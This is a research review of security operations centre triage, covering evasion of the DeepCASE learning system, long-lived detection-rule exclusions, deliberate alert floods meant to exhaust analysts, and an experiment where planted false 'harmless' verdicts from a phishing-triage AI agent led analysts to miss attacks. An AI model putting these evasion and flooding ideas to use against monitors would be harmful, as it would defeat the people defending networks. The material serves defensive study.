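A random sample of ten can miss a few malicious sequences. If five of the 1,146 sequences in an average-sized group were malicious, the sample would contain none of them about 96% of the time. In the test, 238 of the 1,642 groups contained sequences with different risk levels. The analyst can also use the attention weights to see why DeepCASE grouped the sequences, but according to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), nobody had previously checked whether those explanations were correct.

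Van Ede and colleagues also considered an attacker who triggers extra events to make an attack's context look harmless. This can work only if the same event already appears in both a malicious group and a harmless one, which was true of 6.32% of groups. Adding events at random mostly led DeepCASE to send more sequences to analysts. The share rose from 20% with no random events to 98% when they replaced the whole context. An attacker could instead try to create a new group that looks harmless, but DeepCASE always sends new groups to an analyst. If the analyst wrongly accepts the group as harmless, DeepCASE will discard later attacks that match it.

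In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks against DeepCASE*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Stoev (2025) attacked the neural network that processes the context. Small changes to a sequence made the network predict the wrong event, which forces an analyst to step in. The attack succeeded in 62.82% of cases on computer system logs and 93.83% on an intrusion-detection dataset. This is evasion rather than poisoning, and it takes away the time DeepCASE is meant to save. It isn't evidence that an attacker can get DeepCASE to discard an attack.

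### Exclusions that accumulate

Analysts also change future alerts more directly, by adding exclusions to rules that produce too many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines how long these exclusions last. SOCs rarely publish their own rules, so the study used SigmaHQ, a public repository of hand-written detection rules that many commercial and open-source products draw on. The study covers nine years and 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic.

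Revisions carry no marker for a new exclusion, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared each version of a rule with the one before. They counted the exclusion conditions (E), the individual values listed in those conditions (V), and the conditions an event must meet to trigger the rule (S). Writing Δ for the change between versions, a revision counts as a suppression if

(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0), and ΔS ≤ 0

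The test of V catches revisions that add a program name to an existing list without changing the rule's structure. These made up 31% of suppressions. The requirement on S leaves out revisions that make a rule watch for something new and add an exclusion only to reduce alerts from the new part. One author checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not classify 27 of them. Among the rest, 83% of the revisions that the test had identified as suppressions were genuine, and the test caught an estimated 91% of all suppressions.

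Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. Net exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, so growth in the number of rules doesn't explain the net increase in exclusions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked each exclusion from the day it appeared, using the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an exclusion still in place at the end of the study as having lasted at least that long. They estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Just over half of the removals came within the first six months. Exclusions lasted about as long when a rule was the only one covering an attack technique as when other rules covered it too (p = 0.49), so maintainers don't seem to revisit the riskiest exclusions first.

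One rule in the repository detects programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies, as ransomware does before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the rule began excluding everything in the main folders for installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exclusion with ones for the specific programs they run, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

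The explanation Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but didn't test, is that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted a review. The triage system in the example above gets stuck for the same reason.

All of this is ordinary maintenance, and the maintainers were responding sensibly to false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not observe any attackers or a working SOC, but their study gives some idea of how useful the exclusions could be to an attacker. Of the file locations and names listed in the exclusions, a program without special privileges could match 64.1% just by choosing its filename, while 33.0% would require privileged access to a protected folder. The rules are public, so anybody can read the exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also cite work by Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used SIEM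 rules in a real company network. It is therefore plausible that attackers could exploit existing exclusions. Provoking false alarms until a team adds a convenient new exclusion would be a further step, and the study contains no evidence that anybody has done so.

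## False alarms, alert fatigue and deliberate alert floods

An attacker who can't keep an alert out of the queue can try to trigger so many others that analysts reach the real one late or never. Many SOCs already receive more alerts than they can review, so the effect of a deliberate flood depends partly on how analysts handle their usual load.

### Alert fatigue in working SOCs

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their monitoring tools often report security events that didn't happen, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alerts as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually to desensitisation. Some SOCs add to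 the pressure by judging analysts on how many tickets they close.

The researchers interviewed professionals about their work but did not measure how fatigue changes their decisions. Only ten of the 21 interviewees had "analyst" in their job title, and most of the others were engineers or managers. Five of the seven SOCs were in the UK, and the researchers recruited interviewees through senior staff rather than at random.

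The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. It flagged the attackers' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Most SOCs avoid automatic responses in case a false alarm disrupts the business. The Minneapolis staff may have doubted the alert because they were also wary of false alarms, but nobody can tell from the outcome alone.

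Ndichu and colleagues propose a way to measure alert fatigue. A SOC would track the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the fall in accuracy over a shift:

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Here Q(t) is the analysts' accuracy t hours into the shift. A SOC has alert fatigue if one or more of these measures exceeds a limit the SOC has set. Ndichu and colleagues also list ways overloaded analysts cope, such as suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity and trusting the tool's severity score too much. An attacker could exploit all three by keeping an alert's severity low.

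Estimates of how many alerts go unexamined are high but poorly documented. Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for investigating alerts, found in a survey that 55% of alerts go unexamined and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports these results without giving the sample size. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper published by SANS, puts the figure at nearly half in many organisations. The paper's summary gives no source for that number, though it cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts.

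### Benign triggers

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC members and reported in 2019 that some practitioners don't see false positives as much of a problem. Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain this. The people they interviewed distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the detector correctly matched what it was built to detect but the organisation has an ordinary reason for it. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

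In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common these are at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). Its nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Of 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. About 0.01% came from successful attacks, which is the one-in-10,000 figure given in the first section. At five minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours to review. The centre has handled some alerts automatically since 2020. It runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so a company's figures could be quite different.

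Benign triggers are useful to an attacker. These are alerts that correctly describe an event, but that the analyst closes because of something they know about the organisation. If an intruder can produce the same event on the same machine, the analyst has the same reason to close that alert too.

Professionals seem to judge alerts fairly well when they examine them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 SOC employees on real alerts from their own SOC. They made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. The sample was small and came from one organisation, and analysts may be less accurate at the end of a long queue than they are on selected alerts.

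### An experiment with two false-alarm shares

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Roden and Layman (2023) tested how the false alarm rate affects people's decisions. In autumn 2019 they recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through email lists for computing students, two security courses and the university's IT security office, so most were probably students. The volunteers received course credit or entry to a gift-card raffle, regardless of how well they performed.

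The volunteers played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss "impossible travel" alerts, which resemble Microsoft's atypical-travel check. In each alert, an account had signed in from two cities too quickly for anybody to have travelled between them. Participants saw the following details:

- the two cities and the time between the logins
- the number of successful and failed logins from each city
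- the type of internet provider
- the estimated likelihood that the user had a VPN, a service that can make someone appear to be in another place

Participants had a playbook with typical travel times, a level of concern for each city and some rules of thumb. After five practice alerts, each participant judged 50 more. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 real alerts and 43 false alarms, so 86% of its alerts were false. Roden and Layman call this percentage the false alarm rate. They didn't tell participants how reliable the detector was or whether their decisions were right. They also included two alerts as attention checks and excluded one person who failed.

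In these results, sensitivity and precision describe the participants' decisions, not the detector's:

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Median sensitivity (mean) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.86 (0.69) |
| Median precision (mean) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

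The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. The differences in time and precision were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098).

Roden and Layman conclude that cutting the false-alarm share to 50% would make analysts significantly more accurate. But the base rate affects people's precision as it does a detector's, so precision would fall with rarer real alerts even if judgement stayed the same. Let s be the share of real alerts that they escalate and e the share of false alarms that they escalate. Then

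odds that an escalated alert is real = (real alerts / false alarms) × (s / e)

The 50% group had equal numbers of real alerts and false alarms, so a precision of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, means s/e was 4. With the same s/e, the 86% group's 7 real alerts and 43 false alarms would give odds of 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65 to 1, which is a precision of 39%. That group's actual median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%, so the change in the mix of alerts is enough to explain most or all of the fall in precision.

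The nearly equal shares of correct decisions also suggest that judgement changed little. Combined with the mean sensitivities, they imply that participants correctly dismissed about 72% of false alarms in the 50% group and 77% in the 86% group. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary to avoid missing a threat, but on these averages the group as a whole didn't escalate false alarms more readily than the 50% group. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of success, because somebody who dismissed every alert in the 86% group would have missed every attack and still scored 0.86, above the group's average.

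Whether extra false alarms make people miss attacks remains unclear. Participants in the group with 86% false alarms had seven real alerts each, so one miss lowered their sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The group's median sensitivity was slightly higher than the other group's, but its mean was nine points lower. A master's thesis on the same experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), reports sensitivity close to 100% in the group with more false alarms and about 90% in the other. The thesis abstract gives the larger false-alarm share as 96%, which doesn't match the 7 real alerts and 43 false alarms in the later paper.

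The extra time is a stronger sign that behaviour changed, since both groups judged the same number of alerts. Decisions took an average of 15.6 seconds in the 50% group and 21.4 seconds in the 86% group. Roden and Layman suggest that participants put more effort into checking an unreliable detector, or that they saw too few real alerts to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge. If real alerts took about 8 seconds and false alarms about 24 seconds in both groups, the larger share of false alarms in the 86% group would explain the whole difference. Roden and Layman acknowledge that they would need to compare decision times for real alerts and false alarms.

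Every participant finished within an hour, and the two groups gave similar ratings for workload, frustration and confidence in their decisions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the alert mix but can't measure fatigue that builds up over months of shifts.

### When real attacks are rare

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a clearer effect on detection in an experiment with phishing emails. According to Roden and Layman's summary, people became worse at detecting malicious emails as they became rarer, and the decline was roughly logarithmic. The effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Roden adds that people were slowest and least accurate when malicious emails were rarest.

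An 86% share of false alarms may have been too low to produce this effect. The share in the example queue from the first section is 92%, which is between the levels in the two experiments. An attacker who added 2,000 false alarms would raise it to 97%.

Dutt and colleagues (2012) tested how past experience affects people's judgment of alerts. Participants trained on simulated intrusion alerts, either 52% or 12% of which were real, and then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more real attacks caught more attacks in the test and raised fewer false alarms.

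This result suggests that people who had seen more attacks had become better at telling them apart from harmless events. The different mixes of real and false alerts can't explain the result directly, because everyone's test had the same mix. Greater suspicion can't explain it either, because a more suspicious person also raises more false alarms. Roden and Layman don't say who took part in either experiment, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to professionals.

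If the result applies, a long-running flood could do lasting damage, because new analysts who spend their first months dismissing feints would get little practice at recognising real attacks. Training on past incidents might make up for that, but neither experiment tested it.

People's responses also depend on whether they can check an alert. Roden and Layman review research on other alarm systems, which found that operators who had learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tended to comply with it about that often. When they lacked the information to check, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. SOC analysts can usually look up the underlying events, but in a flood they may not have time.

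### How attackers trigger false alarms

Triggering a detector is generally easier than evading it, because activity meant just to set off an alert doesn't have to work as an attack. It only has to raise the detector's score above the threshold, and a series of failed logins may be enough.

More than 20 years ago, researchers showed that attackers can deliberately trigger false alarms in detectors that compare traffic with hand-written signatures. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) describes tools by Patton and colleagues (2001) and Mutz and colleagues (2003) that produce traffic to match the signatures. Tests on Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, showed that the method works. When signatures are public, an attacker can read them to learn what traffic will raise an alert.

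Learned detectors have no such list, but many flag whatever departs from normal behaviour, so an attacker can trigger an alert just by doing something odd. Triage software can react similarly, as DeepCASE did when it sent analysts nearly all sequences with a random context. This is a safe way to fail when an attacker is trying to avoid detection, because a person reviews the activity, but it helps an attacker who wants to use up the analysts' time.

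A feint can cover an intrusion elsewhere. Huang and Zhu give the hypothetical example of an attacker who repeatedly tries to open a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators so busy that they respond too late to the temperature sensor's alert. Tool tests and examples like this show that feints are feasible, but not how often attackers use them.

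A burst of alerts can come from a real attack, so an analyst who dismisses it as a distraction may miss the intrusion. In November 2021, an intruder took over a database server at NCSA and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. Yang and colleagues link about 1,100 alerts to this incident. Nearly all of them concerned the compromised server, and 1,069 came from a single series of login attempts.

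### What a flood does to the queue

The example queue holds 1,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. Suppose the analysts have time for 500 of them, or about 42 hours of work, and choose them at random. They will examine about 41 real alerts on average. If an attacker adds 2,000 feints, that number falls to about 15. For a team that can review C alerts from a queue of N, of which R are real, F feints have this effect:

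expected real alerts examined = C × R / (N + F)

| Feints added | Alerts in the queue | Expected real alerts examined | Chance of opening at least one of five alerts from the same intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,090 | 41 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2,090 | 22 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 3,090 | 15 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 6,090 | 7 | 35% |

The first 1,000 feints help the attacker most. They reduce the number of real alerts the SOC examines by about 20, and the next 1,000 reduce it by only another seven.

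The last column is less alarming than the one before it because analysts can discover an intrusion from any one of its alerts. With 2,000 feints, they would still open at least one of the five alerts 59% of the time, though they might not recognise it as real. An intrusion as noisy as the one at NCSA would be almost impossible to hide this way, but if an intrusion raised a single alert, the chance of analysts reviewing it would fall from 46% to 16%.

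In practice, analysts don't choose alerts at random. If they ranked alerts by risk, low-scoring feints would do little harm, but feints that outscored the real alert would do more harm than the table suggests. Software may also merge repeated alerts. Elastic, for example, has a setting that combines a user's anomalies over an hour, which would reduce a simple flood from one account to a few rows. To get around it, the attacker would have to spread the feints over many accounts, which takes more work and leaves more evidence.

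Floods are also much easier to notice than evasion. An extra 2,000 alerts would be obvious in the example queue, even if the real alert among them was not. A sudden flood therefore best suits an attacker who needs only a few hours, for example to copy data before analysts catch up. A slower flood would attract less attention and might lead the team to add an exclusion, which the study of SigmaHQ rules suggests could stay in place for years after the flood ended.

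### A model of overloaded attention

In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) call a deliberate flood of alerts an "informational denial of service". The attacker exhausts operators' attention, memory and capacity for careful reasoning, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve its genuine users. Training operators or hiring more would help, but Huang and Zhu focus on software that controls which alerts operators notice.

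Their later paper, *RADAMS*, models this attack on an operator who monitors an industrial plant. The attacker launches a series of feints and real attacks against different targets, and each one raises an alert. The series is a Markov renewal process, which means that the type and target of the next attack depend, with some randomness, on those of the current one, and the time between attacks is also random.

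The operator can't see directly whether an alert comes from a feint. They see only a category label, which gives details such as the alert's source and how critical it is. Huang and Zhu write o(s | θ, φ) for the probability that an attack of type θ (feint or real) on target φ gets the label s. Feints tend to get low criticality and real attacks high criticality, but the labels are often wrong. If b(θ, φ) is the long-run share of attacks with that type and target, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a label conceals a particular kind of attack:

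Pr(θ, φ | s) = o(s | θ, φ)·b(θ, φ) / Σ o(s | θ′, φ′)·b(θ′, φ′)

The denominator sums over every combination of type and target. The operator could find the real attacks from accurate labels alone, but has to inspect the alerts when the labels are noisy.

Inspection takes sustained attention. The operator can inspect only one alert at a time, and new arrivals cause stress. The model follows the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding in psychology that performance improves with moderate stress and then declines as stress grows. Once too many alerts have arrived during an inspection, the operator's efficiency ω falls below 1, so a minute of work achieves less than a minute's progress. The operator may also abandon the inspection for a newer alert. The operator therefore dismisses each alert as a feint, escalates it as real, inspects it without reaching a decision, or never inspects it.

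The defence makes some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing their sound or showing them in a pale colour. The operator can still find these alerts but is less likely to switch to them.

For a simple case, Huang and Zhu derive a formula for the chance that an inspection ends in a decision. Alerts arrive independently at an average rate β, each inspection needs time d, and the operator always switches to the next alert that isn't muted. If the software completely hides the m alerts after the one under inspection, then

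P(decision) = p × Σₙ e^(−βd) (βd)ⁿ / n!, with n running from 0 to m

Here p is the probability that the operator can identify the attack given enough time. The sum is the probability that at most m new alerts arrive before the operator finishes.

Suppose an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average and an inspection takes 15 seconds, so βd = 1.5. Suppose also that the operator always reaches a decision when they have enough time (p = 1).

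| Alerts hidden after each one | Inspections that end in a decision | Decisions per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22 |
| 1 | 56% | 28 |
| 2 | 81% | 27 |
| 3 | 93% | 23 |

Hiding one alert lets the operator decide on more alerts, even though they can inspect only half of them. With three hidden, the operator finishes nearly every inspection they start, but starts so few that they decide on barely more alerts than with none hidden. The best number to hide depends on how harmful an unfinished inspection is compared with an alert that nobody inspects.

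The formula depends on the arrival rate and the inspection time only through their product, βd, so doubling the rate of alerts has the same effect as doubling the time each one takes to inspect. Hiding more alerts can't raise the chance of a decision above p, so the method can't make up for an operator who doesn't know how to recognise the attack.

### How well selective muting works

A defender wouldn't know most of these quantities in advance. *RADAMS* therefore describes a program that learns by trial and error, using a standard reinforcement-learning method called Q-learning. For each category label, the program keeps an estimate Q of the long-run cost of muting the next zero, one, two or three alerts. After each inspection it updates the estimate:

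new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (cost just observed + γ × lowest Q for the next label)

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets, and γ discounts future costs. The program usually chooses the action with the lowest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

Huang and Zhu tested the program on a simulated operator. Alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and real attacks took an average of 15 to 20 seconds to inspect. Each alert that the operator didn't fully resolve cost $300, whether it came from a feint or a real attack. Identifying a real attack earned $500 if it targeted physical equipment and $100 if it targeted a data centre.

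"Risk" in this simulation means the expected total cost, with later costs discounted. Muting reduced the risk by 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221, for high-criticality alerts from physical equipment, and by about 16% for the other three labels. The best strategy for every label was to mute three alerts, the maximum allowed, so a higher limit might have reduced the risk further.

These percentages don't measure how many attacks were caught. The calculation assigns the same cost to an unresolved feint as to an unresolved attack, so the operator could lower the risk considerably just by dismissing more feints. The dollar values and the effect of stress are also assumptions, and no people took part in the test.

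The benefit of muting alerts depended heavily on how easily new alerts distracted the operator. It fell from about $200 to about $50 as the number of new alerts the operator could ignore without losing efficiency rose from zero to two. SOC analysts often pick alerts from a queue rather than respond to each one as it appears, so they may lose less efficiency to interruptions than the simulated operator and gain less from muting. All alerts in *RADAMS* come from the attacker, whereas SOCs also get ordinary false alarms.

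Muting can fail completely if feints are cheap. Huang and Zhu gave a simulated attacker $270 a day and set the price of a real attack at $0.04. When a feint cost a tenth as much, the risk rose with the share of feints, and muting brought no benefit once that share passed 80%. At 80%, the budget would pay for about 24,000 attacks a day, feints included, or one every 3.6 seconds. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the attacker did best against an operator without muting by using roughly equal numbers of feints and real attacks. A defence that makes feints more expensive, such as merging repeated alerts, could therefore help muting to work.

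An attacker who learned how muting worked could also exploit it by sending a feint to occupy the operator and launching the real attack a few seconds later, when its alert was likely to be muted. The attacker couldn't be sure when the operator would begin inspecting the feint, but each feint took so little effort that they could keep trying.

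## How analysts respond when the machine's verdict is wrong

An alert may already carry a machine's verdict when an analyst opens it. If an attacker has fooled the machine, the SOC depends on the analyst to overrule it. Incident records are a poor measure of how often analysts do this because they omit attacks that both the machine and the analyst missed. Researchers have instead deliberately given people wrong verdicts and counted how many followed them.

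### False warnings and false reassurance

Automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output or silence over other evidence, can lead to two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes commission errors, in which a person adopts wrong output without checking it, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

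An analyst who escalates a harmless email because a detector called it malicious makes a commission error, which wastes time and may disrupt somebody's work. An analyst who ignores suspicious activity because it raised no alert makes an omission error, which lets the attack continue. Accepting a false harmless verdict fits both definitions, since the analyst follows the machine's explicit answer and doesn't act. For a SOC, it belongs with omission errors because the result is a missed attack.

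*Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, from reliance, which means carrying on as normal when none does. Both are sensible if the detector is accurate, but they can change separately. The paper cites a 2016 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which false alarms affected both, while misses affected only reliance.

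People also make mistakes without a machine's help, so a high error rate isn't enough to show automation bias. Experiments need a comparison group:

effect of a wrong verdict = error rate with the wrong verdict − error rate on the same items with no verdict

### The Microsoft trial

The experiment closest to a SOC's situation is a Microsoft trial of an AI agent that judges emails employees have reported as phishing. The trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst labeled 25 real emails as malicious or not, and couldn't go back to change an answer. Every email came with a folder of evidence, including a screenshot, the source text, a list of links and pictures of the linked pages.

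Analysts who made a good-faith effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on a ranking that combined speed and accuracy. They received four accuracy points for each correct answer on a malicious email and one for each correct answer on a harmless email.

Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written reason for it. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
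- Blind (59 people) saw emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, reasons or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. For each false "harmless" verdict, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on a malicious email and attached a generic reason that fitted the email and contained no details that obviously conflicted with it. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the reason the agent had given for a genuine one.

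This produced ten false harmless verdicts and five false malicious ones. Each analyst's queue contained one of each, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The table gives the share of analysts whose answer matched the agent's verdict. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people reached the agent's answer unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference | p-value |
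|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| **Harmless, wrong** | **46%** | **17%** | **29 points** | **0.001** |

Analysts who saw a false harmless verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the Control group. But the agent's correct harmless verdicts reduced the share of harmless emails these analysts wrongly called malicious from 35% to 14%.

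False malicious verdicts made no significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and adds that the Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but that would leave no time to open the evidence, so the unit is almost certainly minutes.)

### How much of the difference the verdict explains

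Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the main result compares about 26 misses among 56 people with 9 among 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points, which is good evidence of a real effect but leaves its size uncertain. The result also depends on just ten emails, and about five or six people in the Aware group saw each one with a false harmless verdict.

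The result for false malicious verdicts is weaker still. Its interval runs from 13 points fewer errors to 24 points more, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The two effects differ by about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that false benign verdicts mislead analysts more than false malicious ones do.

Queue order is another possible explanation, because it differed between the Aware and Control groups. In the Aware group, the email with the false harmless verdict was always among the last 20, and the other 19 were harmless. Its average position was only two or three places later than in the Control group, so tiredness can't explain much. But people tend to miss attacks more often when attacks are rare, and a long run of harmless emails may have made the Aware group less watchful even without the verdicts.

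The order of the emails could matter more for the time analysts spent. The Aware group saw its correctly flagged malicious emails among the first five, when people may have been slower because they were still learning the task. In the Control group, malicious emails could appear anywhere in the order. The Aware group's extra time is therefore weak evidence that analysts were checking the agent's malicious verdicts with special care.

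The Blind group's results could settle both questions, because that group saw the queue in the same order but without the verdicts. Bono uses those results to work out how much of the productivity gain came from sorting the queue. But neither the main text nor the appendix reports how the Blind group did on the planted errors.

Following the agent's harmless verdicts was also partly reasonable. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct, which matched each queue exactly (four in five and 19 in 20). If an analyst thinks an email is malicious with probability p, calling it malicious earns 4p points on average and calling it harmless earns 1 − p, so calling it malicious is better when p is above 20%.

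A verdict of "harmless" puts p at 5% before the analyst looks at the evidence. To raise p above 20%, the evidence has to be at least 4.75 times as likely to come from a malicious email as from a harmless one. Without a verdict, p starts at 20%, the share of malicious emails in the queue, so any evidence of an attack raises it above 20%. (The Control group didn't know that share.) An analyst who gave the agent's verdicts exactly the weight their accuracy justified would therefore miss more of the planted attacks than one who saw no verdicts.

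A measure from signal detection theory can show whether the verdicts made analysts worse at telling emails apart or just less willing to call them malicious:

d′ = z(share of malicious emails called malicious) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. For emails with harmless verdicts, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.34 for Control and 1.18 for Aware, a small difference given how few planted errors there were. Most of the change seems to come from the Aware group's greater reluctance to call an email malicious. The evidence in the folder was enough for 83% of the Control group to recognise the attack, but many in the Aware group seem to have needed more before contradicting the agent.

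That reluctance helps analysts as long as the agent's errors are ordinary ones. But an attacker who can reliably get emails judged harmless benefits from trust based on the agent's record with other people's emails, and analysts have no way to tell that the 95% figure doesn't apply to the attacker's.

A planted error also differs from a successful evasion, because Bono changed only the verdict, while an attacker has to change the email. That change might look odd to a person, which would make the attack easier to catch than the trial's planted errors. It might also make the email look more ordinary to both the analyst and the agent. The trial can't show which is more common, or how analysts would react to someone who attacked repeatedly.

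Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Bono uses the finding about missed attacks to support the way the product already worked at the time of the trial, so the finding may not be an admission against the company's interest.

### Closing harmless verdicts without review

The agent automatically closes reports it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the emails it flags as malicious. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign protocol" and argues that it saves time, because most reported emails are harmless (88% in the trial's collection) and a team that reviews every report spends most of its review time on them. Bono also concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent classifies as harmless adds little protection, since analysts usually accept that verdict.

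Bono estimated the savings by combining the Aware group's answers on emails flagged as malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, as if nobody had reviewed those emails. If the agent made no errors, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. With precision and sensitivity of 80%, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, the gain would be about fivefold. It would be threefold if, in addition, 20% of reported emails were malicious. Leaving emails the agent judged harmless unreviewed accounted for roughly 80% of the gain in each case, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest.

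Accuracy also seemed to hold up. With the 80% agent, precision rose from 42% in the Control group to 88%. Average sensitivity was 70%, compared with 79% in the Control group, but the difference shrank to four percentage points after Bono adjusted for analysts' experience, and it was not statistically significant.

Even so, the trial's results don't quite support the claim that human review adds little. Analysts in the Aware group still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless. Suppose that the agent flags a share r of malicious emails, that analysts confirm a share a of those, and that they catch a share m of the ones with harmless verdicts. Then

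share of malicious emails caught = r × a + (1 − r) × m

With r at 80% and a at 88%, the SOC catches 70% of malicious emails if it closes those with harmless verdicts without review, and 81% if analysts check them. Analysts would spend about 36 minutes checking the 20 emails with harmless verdicts in each queue. That is more than an hour for each additional attack caught, compared with about four minutes for each attack in the flagged part of the queue. They would also wrongly call two or three harmless emails malicious.

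For ordinary errors, that makes a good case for closing the emails and spending the time elsewhere. But the calculation changes if an attacker has found a way to get harmless verdicts, because r for that attacker's emails is much lower than the average:

| Share of the attacker's emails flagged by the agent | Caught if harmless verdicts are closed | Caught if analysts review them with the verdict | Caught if analysts review them without the verdict |
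|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% | 85% |
| 0% | 0% | 54% | 83% |

The last two columns use the Aware and Control groups' results on the planted errors, so they assume that people would find the attacker's emails about as hard to judge as those errors. The exact figures are uncertain, but the zero in the bottom row follows from the procedure, because under automatic closure no analyst sees an email that the machine judges harmless. An attacker who always gets that verdict can send the same kind of email again. An employee had found each email in this queue suspicious enough to report, and automatic closure dismisses that report on the machine's verdict alone, without a second human opinion.

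There is a reasonable case for automatically closing reported emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono suggests that some organisations found too few attacks per hour to justify spending analysts' time on reported emails at all. Without automatic closure, these organisations would leave most of the queue unread, which would not catch an attacker either. There is also little evidence that attackers often use optimised evasion against deployed detectors. The choice depends on whether the SOC expects attackers to be able to test their emails against the agent. A SOC can also compromise by reviewing a sample of the closed emails.

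The agent's perfect score on Bono's collection is little reassurance here because the collection has only 11 malicious emails. An agent that caught 76% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 11.

### What people learn when they see the outcome

Bono's analysts worked from a stated accuracy figure, but people in the experiments that Aggarwal and colleagues analysed had to learn a detector's accuracy by using it. They played a simple game in pairs for 100 rounds. In each round, one player chose whether to attack a network, an intrusion detector reported a threat or no threat, and the other player chose whether to defend. Both then saw what had really happened.

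Defenders gained 5 points for stopping an attack and lost 15 for missing one. If there was no attack, they lost 5 points for defending and none for doing nothing. Defending was therefore the better choice when the chance of an attack was above 20%, the same threshold as in Bono's scoring.

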